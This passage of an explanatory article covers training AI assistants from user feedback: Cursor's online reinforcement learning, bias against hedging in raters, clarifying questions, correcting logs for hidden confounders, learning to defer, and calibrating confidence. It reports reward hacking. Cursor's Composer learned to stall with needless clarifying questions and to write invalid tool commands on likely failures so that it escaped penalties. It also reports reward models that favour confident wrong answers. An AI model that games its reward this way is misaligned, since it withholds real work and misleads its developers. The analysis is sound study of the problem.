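Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model, Tab, directly on users' choices. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes the method and reports the company's own results.

In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Terven and colleagues' scale gives the same scores for a threshold of 0.25, with acceptance in place of a right answer. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Accounting for size could reduce the bias towards short pieces, though the company doesn't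 report testing this.

According to an outside analysis that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite, Copilot in 2022 used a filter separate from its suggestion model. The filter calculated a score from eleven facts about the situation, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changes the suggestion model, so that everything the model has learned about code can help determine when to show no suggestion.

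Cursor uses a form of reinforcement learning designed for actions taken by the current version of the model, so logs from older versions are unsuitable. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, with 1.5 to 2 hours between the release and the next round of data.

The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over similar use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users had accepted 250 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 253 of 790 from the new one. Almost the whole reduction would then come from suggestions that users would have rejected.

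That is a good result if the aim is to interrupt programmers less. It doesn't show that the accepted code was correct, because the simplified example gives the reward as soon as the user presses the key. A 25% threshold also makes sense only when users can easily recognise and dismiss a bad reply, which is often true of a line of code but not of a wrong dose.

### Why raters mark down hedged replies

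For written replies, developers often rely on ratings or pairwise preferences. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these choices and uses its scores to train the assistant.

Raters' choices can teach the assistant not to hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in preference data that people were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. They identified training on human feedback as a key cause of overconfidence in language models. They also tested nine models between June and November 2023, asking each to say how sure it was of its answers. The models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

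Reward models can pick up the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes ranking four kinds of reply from best to worst: a direct right answer, a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. The payoffs in the worked example (1, 0.7, −1 and −4) follow this order. But all the reward models tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

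Together, these preferences leave no reason to hedge. If a direct reply scores higher than a hedged one whether the answer is right or wrong, it has the higher expected score at any level of confidence, so a better confidence signal wouldn't help. The study also tested a correction to the reward models, which reduced the bias in all of them.

Some dislike of hedges is reasonable, because a doubtful reply gives the user more work. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's replies to questions about capital cities. They relied on the system about 90% of the time both when it sounded certain and when it used a plain statement with no stated doubt, such as "The answer is...". When it sounded doubtful, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

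Misplaced certainty also had lasting effects. In another experiment, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right to trust the system. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, they still scored lower in the later rounds, after the confidence it expressed had become reliable.

Rewarding a model when users accept its replies can discourage hedging, just as rewarding high ratings can. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study in which researchers added hedges to every wrong reply and no right ones. Users then accepted 34% of the wrong replies, down from 59%, and accepted right ones about as often as before. The hedges helped the users, but a developer who rewarded acceptance would have trained the model to drop them.

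When the hedges depended on the model's uncertainty, 69% of the hedged replies were wrong. Acceptance of the right replies that the model hedged fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of the wrong replies it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%. None of the differences in this part of the study was statistically significant, so their exact sizes are unreliable. They still illustrate why developers should look at acceptance separately for right and wrong replies. A good hedge lowers acceptance of wrong replies much more than of right ones, and an overall acceptance rate can't show that difference.

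### Questions as a way to avoid a penalty

Rewards based on users' reactions can also teach a model to ask too many questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Cursor with Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

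Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. According to Cursor, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Nothing in the reward would eventually have discouraged further questions, and without a fix the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, but it doesn't describe the alteration in detail.

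For example, suppose, using invented numbers, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she undoes it, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking scores better. This is true even if the user's reply can't help, and it would still be true if the model asked again on the next turn. A question about a file that is already open would earn as much as one about a missing requirement.

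Composer had earlier learned a similar way to avoid negative rewards. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, but wrote an invalid command. These examples never received a negative reward, so the model learned to write invalid commands for tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

A veterinary practice could make the same mistake by penalising its model only for complaints about doses. The model could then learn to avoid every penalty by asking more questions or passing every message to a nurse. The practice would also need to penalise each question or handover and score what happened afterwards.

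Cursor randomly assigned users to different versions of Composer. It reports that after the new training, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether users keep code is a better sign of its quality than whether they accepted it at first sight. But neither figure measures whether the questions Composer still asks are useful.

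### Judging a question by the turns that follow

A rater who compares a clarifying question with a complete answer usually has to choose before anyone has replied to the question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this leads raters to prefer answers that guess what the user meant. They propose continuing the conversation first and judging the question by the result.

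Their method needs requests for which several people have given the answer they would expect. It then works as follows:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each expected answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each question.
3. The model reads the reply and gives its final answer.
4. A question's score is the share of simulated users who get the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share who would have wanted it.
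5. Training makes the model more likely to give the responses with higher scores. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Two users might ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, one meaning the 1967 film and the other the 2016 film. Answering "Scarlett Johansson" satisfies only the second user. If the model can answer correctly for both films, asking "Which film?" first satisfies both users, so the method prefers asking. If it can answer correctly only for the 2016 film, asking also satisfies only one user, and the method breaks the tie in favor of the direct answer. The label therefore suits the particular model, and no one has to decide whether the request is ambiguous.

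The researchers tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. Each model's score, out of 100, combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the accepted answers it finds.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
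| Always asks, with questions ranked by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with responses ranked by the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by the final answers they led to helped the models learn which question to ask and raised scores by about four to six points over the ordinary reward model.

The evidence that it taught the models when to ask is weaker. Models that could choose whether to ask did so in 56% to 61% of conversations and scored well below those that always asked. Llama 2's decisions to answer directly were correct 61.9% of the time, where a decision counts as correct only if the question is unambiguous and the model's answer is right. Choosing at random while asking the same number of questions scored 55.4%.

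Asking also appeared to help with questions that had only one accepted answer, raising Llama 2's score on these from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. The improvement may also have come from hints given by the simulated user, a language model that had seen the right answer. The researchers discarded its replies only if they contained that answer word for word. A real user who asks where somebody was born doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints.

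The method also barely penalizes asking a question, since it prefers a question to the direct answer if the question satisfies even one more simulated user. A practice could subtract a fixed amount from the question's score, as in the worked example.

Ordinary logs can't supply the whole comparison, because they cover only the response that the owner received. But the practice can link the question, the owner's answer, the final dose and any later correction in one record. It can then easily find questions that owners often leave unanswered or that never change the final reply.

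### How often an assistant asks and how often users interrupt

User interruptions are another possible signal for assistants that work through many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when the assistant begins work and ends when it finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts.

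New users interrupted the assistant in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users who have turned approval off can't reject a bad step before it happens and have to interrupt instead, so the higher interruption rate doesn't mean that the assistant did worse work for experienced users. Automatic approvals also involve no judgement by the user, so developers shouldn't count them as acceptances.

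Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic shows these rates in a chart but doesn't state them in its text. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

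The reasons for stopping are more informative than the totals. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and these were the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
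| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In at least 19% of the interruptions, therefore, users had reasons that don't imply a mistake, such as having enough help or changing the requirements. A developer who penalised every interruption would penalise these too. The 32% in which users supplied context or corrections are more useful for training, because some of them mark points where the assistant could have asked first. Someone would still have to separate the cases where the assistant lacked facts it could have asked for from those where it made an error.

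Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. A well-trained assistant should ask more questions on complex tasks, but an assistant that had learned to avoid difficult work, as Composer had, would also ask more. To tell them apart, a developer has to check whether the user's reply changed what the assistant did next and improved the finished work.

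## Correcting logs for missing reasons and learning when to defer

Even a log that links every question to the finished work records results only for the responses that owners received. To judge how a different policy would have done, a developer has to estimate the missing results from the recorded ones.

### Weighting the results in the log

In an invented example, an earlier version of the assistant handled 1,000 questions about medicines. For each one, it chose at random whether to answer or pass the question to a nurse, with a higher probability of answering if the drug was common.

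| Drug | Messages | Answered | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 500 | 450 (90%) | 405 (90% of answers) |
| Rare | 500 | 100 (20%) | 50 (50% of answers) |

The assistant got 455 of its 550 answers right, or 83%. It would do worse if it answered everything, because the questions it didn't answer were mostly about rare drugs. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each logged result by its propensity, the probability that the logged decision-maker would take that action in that situation. An answer about a common drug counts as 1/0.9 messages, and an answer about a rare one counts as 1/0.2, or five. The right answers add up to 405/0.9 + 50/0.2 = 700 of the 1,000 messages, so the estimated accuracy for always answering is 70%.

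The general formula, which Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, give in a slightly different notation, is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The sum runs over the n logged messages. For message i, xᵢ is what the log records about the situation, aᵢ is the response and yᵢ is the result. The new policy would give that response with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ), and e(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the propensity. For a policy that always answers, π is 1 for answers and 0 for handovers, so the handovers drop out of the sum.

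The estimate is right on average only if the logged decision-maker had some chance of giving every response that the new policy might give, a condition statisticians call overlap. The log must also contain every factor that influenced both the choice and the result. A missing factor of this kind is called a hidden confounder.

### Responses that nobody tried

If the earlier assistant had never answered questions about rare drugs, there would be no results to weight. Very small propensities cause nearly as much trouble. If it had answered 5 of the 500, each would count as 100 messages, and one more right answer would raise the estimate for always answering by ten percentage points. Kallus and Zhou note that developers typically have to cap such weights. Capping makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

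If an action never appears in the log, no analysis of the log can show how good it is. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves this with two imaginary worlds. In both, the logged decision-maker always takes the same action, which has a reward of 0.5. An untried action has a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The two logs are identical, so any method that learns only from them must produce the same policy in both worlds. In at least one world, that policy's average reward is at least 0.25 below that of the best policy. A policy that copies the decision-maker falls 0.5 short in the world where the untried action has a reward of 1.

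A single trial of the untried action shows which world it is and brings the loss to zero. In practice, results vary between messages, so a developer needs more than one trial. But if a receptionist has passed every dosing question to a nurse, the developer learns more about asking for the weight from even a few trials than from ten years of her log.

### When staff had the chart open

A hidden confounder is harder to notice because the log does contain results for the response in question. Suppose staff handled 1,000 dosing questions that look alike to the model. For 700, they had the dog's chart open, answered the question and were right 95% of the time. For the other 300, they had no chart and asked for the dog's weight. The log doesn't record whether they had the chart.

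The propensity for answering is 0.70 for every message, and 665 answers were right. Weighting gives an estimate of 665/0.70 = 950 right answers per 1,000 messages, or 95%, if the model always answered. Now suppose that staff without a chart would guess right one time in three, and so would the model.

| Who answers all 1,000 messages | Right answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weighted estimate | 665/0.70 = 950 | 95% |
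| Staff, with a chart for 700 | 665 + 100 = 765 | 76.5% |
| A model that never sees a chart | About 333 | 33% |

The estimate contains two errors. The first is confounding, which accounts for the gap between 95% and 76.5%. An open chart led staff to answer and also made their answers right, so the 700 messages they answered don't represent the 300 they didn't. The second is treating the staff's answer and the model's answer as the same action, which accounts for the gap between 76.5% and 33%. A nurse who answers reads a weight and does a sum, whereas the model guesses. This is the imitation gap again, affecting an estimate instead of a trained policy.

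With the payoffs from the worked example, an answer that is right 95% of the time is worth 0.75, more than the 0.55 for asking. A developer who trusted the log would therefore train the model to answer every message, a policy whose real value is −2.33.

Recording the exact dose as the action removes the confusion between two kinds of answer, because "60 mg" is the same reply whoever writes it, but the estimate is still wrong. Suppose the dogs weigh 8, 12 or 20 kg equally often. Staff then gave 60 mg in about 233 of the 1,000 messages and were right 95% of the time. Weighting now estimates that 60 mg is right for 95% of all the dogs, when it is right for a third of them, and confounding produces the whole error.

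A bigger log would only reproduce these figures more precisely. In another of Yu's examples, a decision-maker sees a fact that the log doesn't record. The fact is true half the time, and the decision-maker acts exactly when it is true. Things go well in exactly those cases. The log would be the same whether the action or the fact was the cause, but acting every time would always succeed if the action is the cause and succeed only half the time if the fact is.

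Kallus and Zhou describe a case in which confounded records supported a harmful treatment. In an observational study, women on hormone replacement therapy had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In a parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because women receiving it had dangerously more heart disease. Prescriptions then fell by 80%. The state of mind of Copilot's users also goes unrecorded, which suggests that logs of software use can mislead in the same way.

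### Limiting what a hidden reason could do

A developer who suspects a hidden reason but can't recover it can still work out how wrong the estimate might be. The usual tool is the marginal sensitivity model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, build on. It assumes that hidden reasons can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most a factor Γ (gamma):

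1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Here e(x) is the propensity given what the log records, and e(x, u) is the propensity given both that record and the hidden reasons u. If Γ is 1, the hidden reasons do not affect the propensity.

In the log of 1,000 messages, the propensity of 0.70 means odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. With Γ = 2, the true odds could be anywhere from 1.17 to 4.67, which puts the true propensity between 0.54 and 0.82. Each answer could therefore count as 1.21 to 1.86 messages instead of 1.43. The most pessimistic estimate gives wrong answers as much weight as these limits allow.

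A simpler calculation also shows the effect on the 95%. With Γ = 2, the staff's error rate on the 300 messages they didn't answer could be at most double the 5% on those they did. That would add at most 30 wrong answers to the existing 35, so always answering would be right at least 93.5% of the time. The true figure for staff is far lower, because their error rate without a chart is 67%.

If u is whether the chart was open, no finite Γ is large enough. Staff always answered with a chart and never without one, so the true propensities are 1 and 0, and the odds are infinite and zero. Kallus and Zhou instead define the true propensity in terms of the result the action would have had. Under that definition, a Γ of about 13 would just cover the staff's 76.5%, since 67% is about 13 times 5%. But nobody could choose 13 without already knowing how often staff guess right.

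The bounds don't include the model's 33% at any value of Γ, on either definition. Staff would still be right 66.5% of the time even if they would have got all 300 of the other messages wrong. The bounds allow for confounding but not for the difference between a nurse's answer and a model's.

Someone also has to choose Γ. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving each recorded fact out of the propensity estimate in turn and measuring how much the odds change. This assumes that the hidden reason affects the odds about as much as the recorded facts do. At the message desk, leaving out the time of day might change the odds by a factor of 1.2, but that doesn't show how much an open chart changes them.

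The choice of Γ can change which policy looks best. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study of a job training programme, where a method that ignored hidden confounding recommended training nearly everyone. As they increased Γ to allow for more hidden confounding, their method recommended training fewer people and favoured those with more education but lower earlier earnings. They chose Γ by comparing their bounds with bounds from the random assignment of eligibility in the original study, a check that is possible with few logs.

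Conversations with several turns are more vulnerable to bias from missing reasons. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows that this bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, because the method multiplies the weights for every step. If each of ten weights is too large by a factor of 1.2, their product is too large by a factor of about six.

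The bounds are more useful if hidden reasons affect only one decision. In Namkoong and colleagues' example, doctors may choose the first treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using unrecorded facts. They then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. A nurse's replies may follow a similar pattern if the chart affects whether she first answers or asks, but she relies only on the conversation after that.

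### Recording the reason or trying the response

If the log recorded whether the chart was open, the developer would see that staff answered all 700 messages with a chart open and none of the 300 without one. The results for those 300 would still be missing, but the developer would know not to rely on the 95%. If staff did sometimes answer without a chart, the developer could also pick out those answers and see how often staff guessed right.

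The more direct remedy is to test the model's own responses on a random sample. The model could draft replies to 200 randomly chosen messages, and a nurse with the chart could mark each draft before any reach an owner. This avoids both errors, because it measures the model's answers and no hidden reason affects which messages it answers. If a third of the drafts are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27% to 40%, which rules out both 76.5% and 95%. If the nurse chose the messages herself, she might pick the ones that look easy.

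Marking drafts can't show how owners would reply to a question, so the assistant has to send some questions. It could ask for the weight in a random tenth of the dosing messages it would otherwise pass to a nurse. Storing the probability of each response with the record gives the developer exact propensities, which makes later weighting more reliable. The developer should also store everything the assistant received. Namkoong and colleagues point out that even automated systems at technology companies often act on unlogged information.

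### Handing over to someone who knows more

The open chart makes the log a poor guide to the model's answers, but it is also a good reason to pass a message to the nurse. Methods for learning to defer train a model to make that choice. Their objective can be written as

L = E[(1 − s(x)) × model's loss + s(x) × (person's loss + c)]

The policy defers with probability s(x), and c is the cost of the person's time. To minimise L, the policy should defer whenever the person's expected loss plus c is less than the model's expected loss.

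Madras and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses an objective of this kind to train one function to make predictions and another to decide when to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 method trains a single predictor to do both, according to the literature review in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* by Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022). The predictor scores deferring as one more option alongside the possible answers.

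A log of staff decisions is good evidence for the person's side of this objective, even if it omits their reasons. If staff keep opening charts as they did before, their average past result should predict fairly well how they will do with similar messages. In the log of 1,000 messages, staff gave 700 answers worth an average of 0.75 each and asked 300 questions worth an average of 0.55 each, so the average across all messages was 0.69. Subtracting 0.5 for the handover leaves 0.19.

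| Policy for all 1,000 messages | Value estimated from the log | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model always answers | 0.75 | −2.33 |
| The model always defers | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The model always asks | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The log overstates only the value of answering. A model trained on it to choose between answering and deferring would therefore never defer, even though deferring is better by about 2.5 points per message. Asking is better still, because the owner can supply the weight. The objective above leaves out asking, so a developer has to add it.

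### Deferring when the log has hidden reasons

Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, combine learning to defer with the bounds based on Γ. In their simplest example, a person or an algorithm chooses between two treatments, and a hidden fact that is true half the time determines which one works better. The person can partly observe this fact and picks the better treatment 80% of the time. The table shows the benefit of each policy. (The paper counts losses, so its signs are the other way round.)

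| Policy | Hidden fact true | Hidden fact false | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always treatment A | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always treatment B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The person chooses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The best policy is to leave the choice to the person. But in the log, the person mostly gave treatment A to those it helped, so weighting estimates treatment A's average benefit at 1.6. A method that relies on this estimate would give everyone treatment A and never defer. With Γ = 4, the true size of the hidden influence here, treatment A's worst-case average benefit is 1.0, which is less than the person's 1.2, so Gao and Yin's method defers.

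The method alternates between finding the weights, within the limits set by Γ, that make the current policy look worst and adjusting both the choice of treatment and the rule for deferring to do better under those weights. It does not weight the person's results. Gao and Yin prove that, given enough data and a large enough Γ, a trained system that beats a baseline policy in the worst case will also beat it in use. A developer can use the staff's current decisions as the baseline.

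They tested the method on several kinds of data:

- **Simulated cases.** With a true Γ of about 12, an algorithm that allowed for hidden confounding but couldn't defer almost never did better than the simulated people. The version that could defer beat them when its Γ was close to the true value.
- **Loans and strokes.** The researchers took real records of loan applicants and stroke patients and simulated the people who made the decisions. Their method did best when Γ was right. When they set Γ too high, it gained less but still improved on the baseline. Methods that ignored hidden confounding improved on the baseline for the loans but not consistently for the strokes.
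- **Human labels.** Five people had judged whether sentences were scientific, and the researchers created confounding by deleting some of the records. Their method did best over a wide range of Γ.

A variant that chooses which person to defer to did better than the basic method when the simulated people had different amounts of hidden information. At the message desk, such a variant could send dosing questions to the nurse who always opens the chart.

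In all these tests, the researchers simulated the hidden information or created the confounding themselves, so the results don't show how much real staff know that isn't in their logs. The method also assumes that an action is the same whoever chooses it. That is reasonable for approving a loan or prescribing aspirin, and would be for a message desk that chooses between booking an appointment and telling the owner to wait a day. It doesn't work for a log that just says "answered", because the model's answer may be much worse than the nurse's.

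### Deferring in time

The objective above treats each decision separately, but the best moment to defer may come several turns before the model gets something wrong. Suppose an owner writes that her dog has eaten chocolate. The assistant could ask how much, what kind and how long ago, and then pass the message to a vet. Each question is sensible by itself, but by the time the owner has answered them all, the vet may have fewer treatment options.

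Joshi and colleagues' method compares deferring now with deferring one step later, allowing for the chance that the model may defer again after that. Because the data leave some uncertainty about how patients will respond, it repeats the comparison under many plausible models of their response. It defers if deferring now is better, even after subtracting a penalty for deferring, in more than a chosen share of these models. Joshi and colleagues suggest that experts in the field should choose the penalty and set it lower for critical care than for chronic illness.

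They report a better trade-off between results and the number of handovers on simulated and real data in which conditions changed over time. Their formulation assumes that the experts' past decisions depended only on the patient's recorded state. If the experts also acted on unrecorded reasons, the resulting errors could compound over several steps, as Namkoong and colleagues found.

### What to show the person who takes over

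When the assistant passes a message to a nurse, it can include a draft reply or a note about what it thinks is missing. Learning which helps is difficult when each side has information the other lacks. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study a repeated game in which a machine sees one set of facts and sends a recommendation to a person, who sees another set of facts and then acts. Both see the action and its reward. The person always makes the final decision, so the game describes the advice that accompanies a handover but not the decision to hand over.

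They measure regret, which is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best pair of policies. Let K be the number of actions, N₁ the number of policies the machine could follow and N₂ the number the person could follow. If the two sides share all their information and know each other's options, they can keep regret to at most

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂))

With private information, worst-case regret is at least a constant times √(TN₁), where N₁ is the number of policies the machine can choose from. This holds even if there are only two actions and the person's policy never changes. Increasing N₁ from 1,000 to a million multiplies this lower bound by about 32. If the person has just one policy, the same increase multiplies the bound for shared information by only 1.4.

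The difference arises because the machine has data only on what the person did with the recommendation she received. It can't infer what she would have done with another one, because her decision also depended on facts it doesn't have. In the worst case, it has to try its policies one at a time. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that learning can be much faster if the machine and the person can learn independently and there are few possible recommendations. A practice might therefore do better with three or four standard notes, such as "weight missing", than with free text that is different every time.

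It may also be better to show the nurse nothing. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, train a policy to decide when a person should see extra information. They define the value of the information as the expected reduction in the person's error rate from seeing it. The best policy shows the information only where this value is positive, and starts with the cases where it is largest if showings are limited. Nobody can see the same case for the first time both with and without the information, so they used data in which different people had judged each case under the two conditions.

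In one task, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, sometimes with a model's prediction. In another, they identified objects in noisy images, sometimes with a model's list of likely categories. The last column gives the learned policy's best result and the limit on how often it could show the prediction or list.

| Task | Never shown | Always shown | Shown selectively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
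| Emails | 79% right | 76% right | 81% right (limit 30%) |
| Images | 77% right | 85% right | 86% right (limit 90%) |

A simpler policy showed the information whenever a classifier's uncertainty about the case was high. On the emails, it never did better than showing no information. Giacchetta and colleagues explain that uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the information would help the person.

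They then tested the learned policy with 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or images. For some, the policy determined when they received the information, and others decided for themselves when to request it. On the images, people were right 80% of the time with the policy and 77% when they decided for themselves. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

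People followed the email predictions 85% of the time when the policy provided them and 96% of the time when they had asked for them. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to follow advice they didn't request. A hidden confounder could also explain some of the gap, because people who asked for a prediction were probably less sure of their own judgement and so more likely to follow the prediction.

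A practice could test its handovers by attaching the model's draft to a random half of them. If nurses get 2% of doses wrong without a draft and 3% wrong with one, the drafts do harm on average, and the assistant should pass on only the owner's message. Drafts might still help with some kinds of question, so the practice should compare the error rates for each kind.

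## Getting a confidence signal and acting on it

The thresholds, training labels and deferral methods described so far all need an estimate of p, the probability that the model's answer is right. Developers estimate p from five main kinds of confidence signal, which differ in the resources they require and the mistakes they miss.

### Five signals and how they fail

Suppose an owner asks how long her dog's ear drops keep once opened, and the model drafts the reply "four weeks".

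The signal that takes the least computation is the token probabilities, because the model already assigns one to each token as it writes and a program can read them off. If "four" had a probability of 0.6 and "weeks" 0.9, their geometric mean would be √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73. But as with the nurses' three wordings about food, this figure mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about how to phrase it, such as whether to write "four weeks" or "28 days".

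In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested token probabilities as a confidence signal on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers usually grade such a signal by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A small classifier using two token-probability statistics had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84 on four of the models, but only 0.64 on the largest.

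P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022, needs one more short pass through the model. A program shows the model the question and the drafted answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. It then compares the raw scores, called logits, that the model gives to the tokens "True" and "False". If z is the first logit minus the second, then

P(True) = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For example, a z of 3 gives 0.95. The weakness is that the model evaluates its own answer, so whatever led it to write "four weeks" may also lead it to approve that answer.

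Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids the problem of wording. The model answers the question several times, as in the relabelling procedure, but a program groups the answers by meaning instead of comparing them with a reference. If six of ten answers mean four weeks, the agreement is 60%. The model must generate ten answers instead of one, and grouping them often requires another language model.

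Measuring agreement doesn't reveal errors that the model makes consistently. If most of its training text described an older version of the drops, all ten answers might be "three months", giving 100% agreement. A hundred more samples wouldn't help, because they would come from the same model. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their sampling method in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*. Finding such an error requires outside evidence, such as the leaflet or a nurse.

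The model can also state its confidence in words, for example "I'm 80% sure". This adds only a few tokens and works even if the developer can't see the model's internal numbers. In a review, Terven and colleagues cite a finding by Xiong and colleagues that such statements are often overconfident and that some ways of asking for them help more than others. The review also cites evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to state useful probabilities.

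The fifth signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To build one, a developer runs the model on a few hundred labelled questions, saves the activations from one layer and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label. The probe takes very little compute to run and can score a question before the model writes anything. But it needs access to the activations, and like a relabelled model, it may learn to detect a topic, such as rabbits, instead of doubt.

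### Turning a score into a probability

A raw P(True) of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model is right 95% of the time. Logistic calibration fits two numbers, α and β, to answers that someone has already marked right or wrong:

p̂ = σ(αz + β)

Suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = −0.7 (invented values). The calibrated probability for the reply with z = 3 is then σ(0.8), or about 0.69. A gate with a threshold of 0.65 would release "four weeks", while one with a threshold of 0.85 would withhold it and send "I don't know". To pass the stricter gate, a reply would need a z above 4.87, which is a raw P(True) of more than 99%. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are.

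Calibration doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. As long as α is positive, a higher z gives a higher p̂, so the AUROC stays the same. In Terven and colleagues' experiments, calibration reduced the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 and left the AUROC at 0.779. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the signal ranks a wrong answer above a right one, only a better signal can correct the order.

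### A trained selector compared with a retrained model

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues published a comparison of two ways to improve on a calibrated P(True) gate. One trains the model to answer or say "I don't know". The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate selector to judge its answers.

They tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions. The main test used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, and a second used 500 from NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries. They evaluated every method at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, using their scoring rule described earlier, which gives abstaining a score of 0.

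To build the selector, they had the model answer 2,000 training questions four times each. They then trained a small add-on to the same model to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right, and calibrated its scores on 500 other questions. For the reinforcement learning, they tried four variants that differed in three ways:

- Some compared each sampled response with three others, and some with seven.
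- Some practised each question at a single threshold, and some at all three training thresholds.
- Three based the reward on the threshold in the prompt, and one always used 0.75.

This table gives averages over the two test thresholds and, for the trained methods, three training runs. The error rates pool all the answers given.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among those | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among those | Score |
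| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Raw P(True) gate | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| Calibrated P(True) gate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
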